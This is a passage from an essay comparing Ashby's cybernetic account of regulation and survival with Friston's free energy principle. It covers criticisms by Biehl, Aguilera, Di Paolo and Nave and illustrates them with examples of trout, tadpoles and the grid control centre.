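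Ruffini (2026), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, used a different definition, based on the length of computer programs. A regulator succeeds if it makes the world's output easier to compress. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the shortest program for the output shrinks when the regulator is on. The regulator contains a model if knowing its program shortens the shortest description of the world, and the number of bits saved is their mutual information, M. Ruffini assumed that shorter programs are more probable, and proved that the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the output x, obeys

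P(world, regulator | x) ≤ C · 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. If Δ is 20 bits and M is 5, the bound is C divided by about 33,000. Ruffini compares this with the internal model principle for an ordinary on/off thermostat. The thermostat has no component that adds up past errors, so it cannot hold the temperature exactly constant and has no internal model in the engineers' sense. It does have one in Ruffini's sense, because its rule reflects the fact that heating warms the room.

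Ruffini's conclusion that a regulator with a large Δ is very unlikely to have a small M does not follow from the inequality alone. When someone mutes a radio that is playing static, silence replaces a long, incompressible output, so Δ can be arbitrarily large. But the regulator's program is little more than "press", and M cannot be much larger than the length of that program. The inequality still holds and makes each particular stretch of static improbable, but the radio could have played about 2^Δ different stretches, and their small probabilities can add up to a large one. Like response c and the doorstop, the mute button works without information about what it regulates.

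### Friston's own derivation

Friston doesn't need the good regulator theorem, since his 2013 derivation never uses it. He assumed a system that changes partly at random, has a Markov blanket and has reached a steady state. There is a separate dispute about whether living things ever reach a steady state.

Later versions of Friston's argument, such as his 2019 monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, are easier to follow. Each blanket state has an average internal state and an average external state. Suppose a reading of b in an animal's skin goes with an average internal state of 2b and an average outside temperature of 3b. Multiplying the average internal state by 1.5 then gives the average outside temperature. Friston uses a rule of this kind, called a synchronization map, to treat internal states as encoding beliefs about external ones. The map exists only if any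 two blanket states with the same average internal state also have the same average external state. He then argues that the internal states change as if to minimize the free energy of these beliefs.

Virgo and colleagues began their work partly to understand the 2019 argument without its approximations and technical assumptions. Their rule for attributing beliefs resembles the synchronization map, and they derive it from a closed collection of states much as Friston derives the map from a steady state. They do not know whether the two are precisely connected. If the resemblance is more than superficial, the beliefs Friston attributes to a system may also depend on an observer's choices, and may be just as trivial when the system is simple.

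In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai identified faults in the 2013 version of the derivation. They found that Friston had rewritten the equations of motion in a way that is not valid for every system with a Markov blanket, and they gave counterexamples to his central result as he had stated it. They also showed that where the result does hold, the encoded belief already equals the true distribution of the external states. The divergence term in free energy is then always zero, so the system has no inaccurate belief to improve. They concluded that Friston had not justified describing the process as Bayesian inference, though they did not rule out that the general idea could be made to work. Friston and two colleagues replied that year, discussing the extra conditions on how the parts of the system affect one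 another and the difference between exact and approximate inference.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera and colleagues tested the later argument on linear systems with random noise, which are among the simplest it could apply to. Few of these systems met the argument's conditions. Those that did lacked the usual asymmetry between perception and action found in living things, which generally affect their surroundings differently from how their surroundings affect them.

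Aguilera and colleagues also found a mistake in the step that connects a system's behaviour with inference. Friston's argument treats the change in the average internal state as if it were the average of the changes in internal states. The two are equal only if the system's history makes no difference. In an animal whose skin warms quickly while its internal states lag behind, the average internal state for the current skin reading changes as fast as the reading does. The actual internal states catch up slowly, and how far they have to go depends on what happened earlier.

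These criticisms apply to the claim that anything with a Markov blanket at steady state encodes beliefs. They do not apply to simulations such as Friston's embryo, in which the programmers gave every cell a generative model, or to the theory that brains have such models. Neuroscientists can test that theory by looking for the predictions and errors.

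## Whether survival means staying in probable states

Friston derives both an organism's beliefs and an account of its survival from the assumption of a steady state, in which the probability of finding the organism in each of its states never changes. Some states are then always common and others always rare. The organism survives by keeping to the common ones, so its average surprise stays low. Ashby defined survival without probabilities. An animal survives while a few essential variables stay within their limits, however often it visits each part of the permitted range.

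### Limits and probabilities

The two definitions usually agree, because most animals spend most of their lives in states that do them no harm. But suppose a trout lives in a stagnant pond, where its blood oxygen is low enough to damage its organs 60% of the time, marginal 35% of the time, and healthy 5% of the time. If these frequencies are used as probabilities, the surprise of the damaging state is −ln 0.60, or 0.51, and the surprise of the healthy state is −ln 0.05, or 3.00, so a trout that tried to keep its surprise low would avoid the healthy state.

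Averaging surprise over time does not distinguish healthy states from dangerous ones. The trout's average surprise is 0.82, and it would still be 0.82 if the fish were healthy 60% of the time and in danger 5% of the time. The formula includes the probabilities of the states but not their effects on the fish.

Friston can reply that the distribution describes a kind of creature, not one animal's history. He and two co-authors gave this answer in 2012 to the "dark room" puzzle, which asks why an animal that avoids surprise does not find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Their answer was that most animals are not the kind of creature that lives in dark rooms, so they would find the room surprising. In the same way, we can measure the pond trout against a typical one:

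| Blood oxygen | Pond trout's time | Surprise on its own record | Typical trout's time | Surprise for a typical trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging | 60% | 0.51 | 2% | 3.91 |
| Marginal | 35% | 1.05 | 8% | 2.53 |
| Healthy | 5% | 3.00 | 90% | 0.11 |

The pond trout's average surprise is 3.24 under the typical trout's probabilities, compared with 0.38 for a typical trout. This is the right result, but someone has to decide which trout are typical. If a biologist counts every living trout and pollution has reached every river, the damaging state may be the typical one. If she counts only healthy trout, she first needs a standard of health, such as Ashby's limits. She also cannot solve the problem by watching one trout long enough to find its true distribution, because every trout dies and stays dead, which makes death its most probable state in the very long run.

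Natural selection is a better candidate for explaining these expectations. Trout may expect plenty of oxygen because fish that stayed in water with less left fewer descendants. But this explanation starts from the fact that a lack of oxygen kills trout, and the low probability of finding them without it follows from that fact. Rare states are also not always harmful. A healthy queen honeybee mates on only a few flights early in her life. To count these flights as unsurprising, Friston has to make their probability depend on her age and circumstances.

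One can translate Ashby's definition into Friston's terms by giving every state outside the limits a probability of zero, which makes its surprise infinite. But countless distributions do this while assigning different probabilities to the permitted states, so Ashby's limits don't determine which of those states an animal should prefer.

Friston's surprise also concerns sensations, which can be ordinary even when the body is in trouble. The urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up, so people breathing air with too little oxygen often feel well until they pass out. Pilots train in low-pressure chambers to learn the early signs. An ultrastable machine with no oxygen sensor would do no better than an untrained pilot. But by Ashby's definition, a pilot short of oxygen is failing to regulate an essential variable, even though the pilot's sensations may have low surprise.

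### Ultrastability and learning

The chilled animal in the earlier example kept the same generative model. If the model had been wrong about the effects of moving, the animal might have gone on making the same useless movement. Ashby's second loop is for cases like this, when the ordinary responses fail.

The homeostat keeps its settings until it fails, then jumps to a random setting. The nearest equivalent in Friston's theory is learning, which revises the model. He treats learning as a slower descent on free energy, in which each error changes the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it. Descent is more efficient than random jumps when there are many parameters and small changes give useful information. But it can get stuck where every small change increases free energy, and a random jump may get out.

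Learning and ultrastability also differ in what counts as success. Suppose the chilled animal can't find any warmth and learns that its surroundings are usually cold, which raises its prior probability of cold from 0.2 to 0.8. The probability of a chill rises from 0.26 to 0.74, and the surprise of a chill falls from 1.35 to 0.30. Moving into the sun would also have lowered the animal's surprise to 0.30, but after learning it is still cold.

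The homeostat cannot adapt in this way, because its settings change but its limits don't. Modellers who use active inference can get the same result by fixing some of the animal's expectations, such as a healthy body temperature, so that learning cannot revise them. They often attribute these expectations to evolution. The fixed expectations then serve the same purpose as Ashby's limits, and minimizing free energy explains how the animal meets these expectations but not why they are the right ones.

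### "Organisms" and "environments"

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, separated two meanings of "self-organizing". In the first, a system's parts start out independent and then form connections. Ashby had no objection to this meaning but preferred to call it "self-connecting". In the second, a system changes from a bad organization to a good one, for example by reversing a feedback that makes errors grow. Ashby denied that any machine can do this by itself. The change has to come from something outside the part that improves, as with the hidden variable in his 1947 argument.

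The homeostat's magnets get a better organization only because the stepping switches act on them. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a 2004 reprint of Ashby's paper, compared the random resetting to mutation in evolution and stressed that the machine has no inner tendency to change itself. Ashby thought the phrase "self-organizing" was so confusing that people should probably let it die out.

Friston's organisms do not organize themselves in Ashby's strict sense either, because the equations for an organism and its surroundings stay the same. Free energy is a way of describing what those equations already imply. Friston uses "self-organization" to mean that the organism's states do not disperse. Ashby once came close to this meaning. In a 1961 handout, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, he tied self-organization to a fall in the entropy of a system's behaviour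 as an observer records more of it. But Friston's analysis starts with a system at steady state, whose entropy is no longer falling, so by the handout's test that system has already finished organizing itself.

In the 1962 paper, Ashby also claimed that every isolated system with unchanging, deterministic laws will develop "organisms" that are adapted to their "environments". He argued that systems go to equilibrium and that most of their states are not equilibria, so a system leaves many states and stays in a few. He called this process selection.

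Ashby illustrated this with a computer whose memory holds digits from 0 to 9. It repeatedly takes two of them, multiplies them and replaces the first of the two with the last digit of their product. The product is odd only if both digits are odd, so the even digits gradually replace the odd ones. Zero multiplied by anything is zero, so the zeros then replace the other even digits. Ashby described this as a struggle for survival that the zeros win because they are the digits best suited to that world.

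As the zeros show, Ashby would count anything that resists change under the laws of its system as an organism here. Even so, the claim is too strong. As Shalizi points out in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, some chaotic systems never go to equilibrium. A double pendulum without friction, for instance, would never come to rest. Shalizi suggests replacing "equilibrium" with the modern term "attractor", a set of states that a system approaches and then stays in or near.

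With that change, Ashby's claim resembles Friston's 2013 claim that life is an "inevitable and emergent property" of any system that changes at random, is ergodic and has a Markov blanket. In the long run, the share of time an ergodic system spends in each state equals that state's probability. Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 interacting particles and picked out a cluster with a Markov blanket. He found that events inside the cluster could be used to predict the movements of particles outside it.

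Both men treat an organism as one part of a larger system that includes its surroundings, and both set a low standard for being alive. But Ashby's system can start in any state and selects its "organisms" as it settles. Friston assumes that a system has already settled and has a Markov blanket, then describes how it will look. He uses "inevitable" to mean that anything meeting these conditions will look as if it is maintaining itself, not that a soup of chemicals will produce such a thing.

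### The enactivist objections

Enactivists hold that cognition arises from an organism's activity in producing and maintaining itself. They start from the theory of autopoiesis, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of chemical processes that regenerates itself and separates itself from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, reactions make the membrane that keeps the reacting molecules together. Friston claimed in 2013 that his analysis accounts for autopoiesis, and some of his followers have said that it incorporates the enactivists' theory.

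Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer rejected these claims in 2022, objecting that Friston had relied on a loose analogy between two kinds of persistence. A pebble in a stream persists because it is hard, and its surface may well satisfy the definition of a Markov blanket. Unlike the pebble, a cell has to make its own surface, because its parts are precarious, meaning that each would decay or stop working without the others. An unchanging probability distribution does not show which of these two ways a system persists.

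The blanket also captures little of how an organism depends on its environment. Some diving insects breathe from a bubble of air they carry underwater. Whether one draws the blanket around the insect alone or around the insect and its bubble, it specifies which variables give information about which others. For enactivists, the important fact is that the bubble lets the insect live underwater.

Their third objection is that organisms have histories. At a steady state, the probabilities of an organism's states do not change, but a tadpole becomes a frog and never turns back into a tadpole. What an organism does at one stage affects what it can do later. A person who learns the violin acquires both new movements and a new standard for judging them. An organism may also die before it has time to reach a steady state.

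Di Paolo and his co-authors did not rule out that a future version of the principle could deal with these problems, and they accepted that models based on free energy can be useful for interpreting particular data. The objection about history seems to me the hardest one to defend Friston's 2013 argument against, because the argument requires an unchanging distribution as its starting point.

### Nave and the control centre

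*Every body's gotta eat* (Nave, 2022), a philosophy thesis from the University of Edinburgh, argued against Friston using the example of the control centre for Britain's electricity grid. The centre keeps the power lines at 400 kilovolts by forecasting demand, adjusting prices and calling on reserves such as a hydroelectric station in Wales. It even has to succeed at this to keep running, because it needs electricity and its backup generators would eventually run out in a blackout.

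But the centre's wires and transistors would survive the blackout, and it could start again when the power returned. A cell's membrane and enzymes break down unless the cell keeps repairing and replacing them. The cell therefore depends on its own activity to exist, whereas the centre depends on its activity only to keep running. Nave argued that Friston's principle misses this difference because it reduces life to stability under disturbance, which a pendulum also has. Friston's supporters must then either treat talk of goals as a convenient fiction or attribute goals to pendulums.

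The contrast is less sharp than Nave made it. Bacterial spores and dried tardigrades can survive for years with almost no metabolism and revive when conditions improve, rather like the control centre. Nave could answer that only an active organism can make a spore, and that no control centre builds its own transistors.

This is close to Nave's own proposal, which comes from the work of the theoretical biologists Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno. They use "constraint" for a structure that directs a process without being used up by it, as a blood vessel directs the flow of blood. In an organism, the constraints form a closed loop. The vessels carry the oxygen that the heart needs to maintain its tissue, and the heart pumps the blood that keeps the vessels alive. Nave preferred this account to the enactivists' usual one, which describes a loop of processes and neglects the structures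 that the processes build.

Nave also objected to describing an organism by a fixed set of variables and equations. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any of them flew, and nobody could have listed flight among the possible uses of the first feathers. Nave developed the critique into a book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025), which takes Friston's central claim to be that a living system survives by repeating its "most likely" pattern of activity.

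### Whether the objections apply to Ashby

Nave's thesis criticizes Ashby directly. It quotes a passage from the 1962 paper in which Ashby compared living things with a hanging pendulum and a run-down watch, and attributed the difference to "simply the scale of the events". The homeostat is open to the same objection as the control centre, because Ashby chose its limits and its magnets and coils remain intact when it is switched off.

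Ashby did have an account of where an animal's limits come from. In a summary that Shalizi quotes from *Design for a Brain*, he argued that the forms most resistant to change include those that reproduce, and that genes supply an animal's mechanism for adapting. Selection can therefore explain why a trout needs a certain level of oxygen. But Ashby's theory can describe an animal keeping every essential variable within limits without describing the animal as building the organs that do the regulating, so his account of regulation is still not an account of self-production.

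Matthew Egbert defended Ashby in *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive*, a reply to the philosopher Stefano Franchi. Franchi had argued that Ashby's work leads to a view of organisms as passive machines that "sleep" until something disturbs them. Egbert answered that living things have to work to keep their essential variables within limits, and that Ashby was studying adaptation rather than autonomy. This is a fair defence of the homeostat, but it is less convincing for the 1962 paper, where Ashby said a computer could give insight into "the so-called spontaneous generation of life".

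The objection about history is weaker against Ashby than against Friston. Ashby's definition of survival does not depend on how often an animal visits each permitted state, so an animal can change its habits completely and still survive. But a tadpole needs working gills and an adult frog does not, so the list of essential variables may have to change during an animal's life, and Ashby did not explain how.

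The enactivists' own theory may also owe something to Ashby. Maturana and Varela described an autopoietic system as a homeostatic machine that keeps its own organization constant. In 2010, Tom Froese and John Stewart suggested that Ashby had contributed to the theory. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, agreed with them that the theory of autopoiesis is too abstract, but considered self-production radically incompatible with Ashby's approach. They have a point, because a regulator in Ashby's sense must exist before it can regulate anything, whereas the processes a cell regulates also produce the cell.

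### Replies on Friston's behalf

Some philosophers have tried to reconcile the two sides by looking at habits instead of cells. A habit has what enactivists call sensorimotor autonomy if its pattern of perceiving and acting sustains itself. A person who walks the same way to work each day comes to expect the route, the expectation guides the next walk, and the habit fades if the person stops. Julian Kiverstein has argued that free energy minimization explains how such patterns sustain themselves. That may be right, but smoking is also a self-sustaining habit and, as with the trout, the smoker's next cigarette is highly probable even though it is bad for the smoker's lungs.

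Others appeal to allostasis, a term that Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced in 1988 for keeping the body stable by changing its settings in advance, as when heart rate rises before a race. In active inference, the brain's predictions about the body can change with the situation, so an organism need not return to one fixed condition. This resolves the objection from critics who take a steady state to mean a constant heart rate. However, it does not distinguish healthy changes from harmful ones, since chronic stress also raises blood pressure in anticipation of demands that may never come.

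Friston's group has extended its account to whole trajectories as well as states. *An approach to non-equilibrium statistical physics using variational Bayesian inference* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2024) starts with a generative model of how coupled things, or their trajectories, depend on one another. Ramstead and his colleagues argue that this is easier to work with than the random dynamical systems of the earlier proofs, and that it covers open systems and systems away from equilibrium.

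Using a distribution over trajectories instead of states helps account for the tadpole. If a frog spends a quarter of its life with gills, a single distribution over its states gives gills a surprise of 1.39 nats at any age. A distribution over trajectories can make gills probable in the first weeks and almost impossible three years later. But a typical trajectory also ends in death, so an animal that dies of old age can keep its surprise low without surviving. The modeller also still has to choose the set of possible trajectories in advance, which Nave says no one can do for a living thing.

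Organisms constantly replace their matter. In 2025, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead addressed this with an algorithm that finds Markov blankets whose members change over time, so that a particle can belong to an object's surroundings at one moment and to its boundary or interior at the next. In their tests, it identified the parts of a simulated cell and of a burning fuse. The material that makes up a blanket can therefore change during an organism's life. But the algorithm finds the cell and the flame by the same statistical criterion, even though a cell builds enzymes and a membrane that keep it going and a flame does not.
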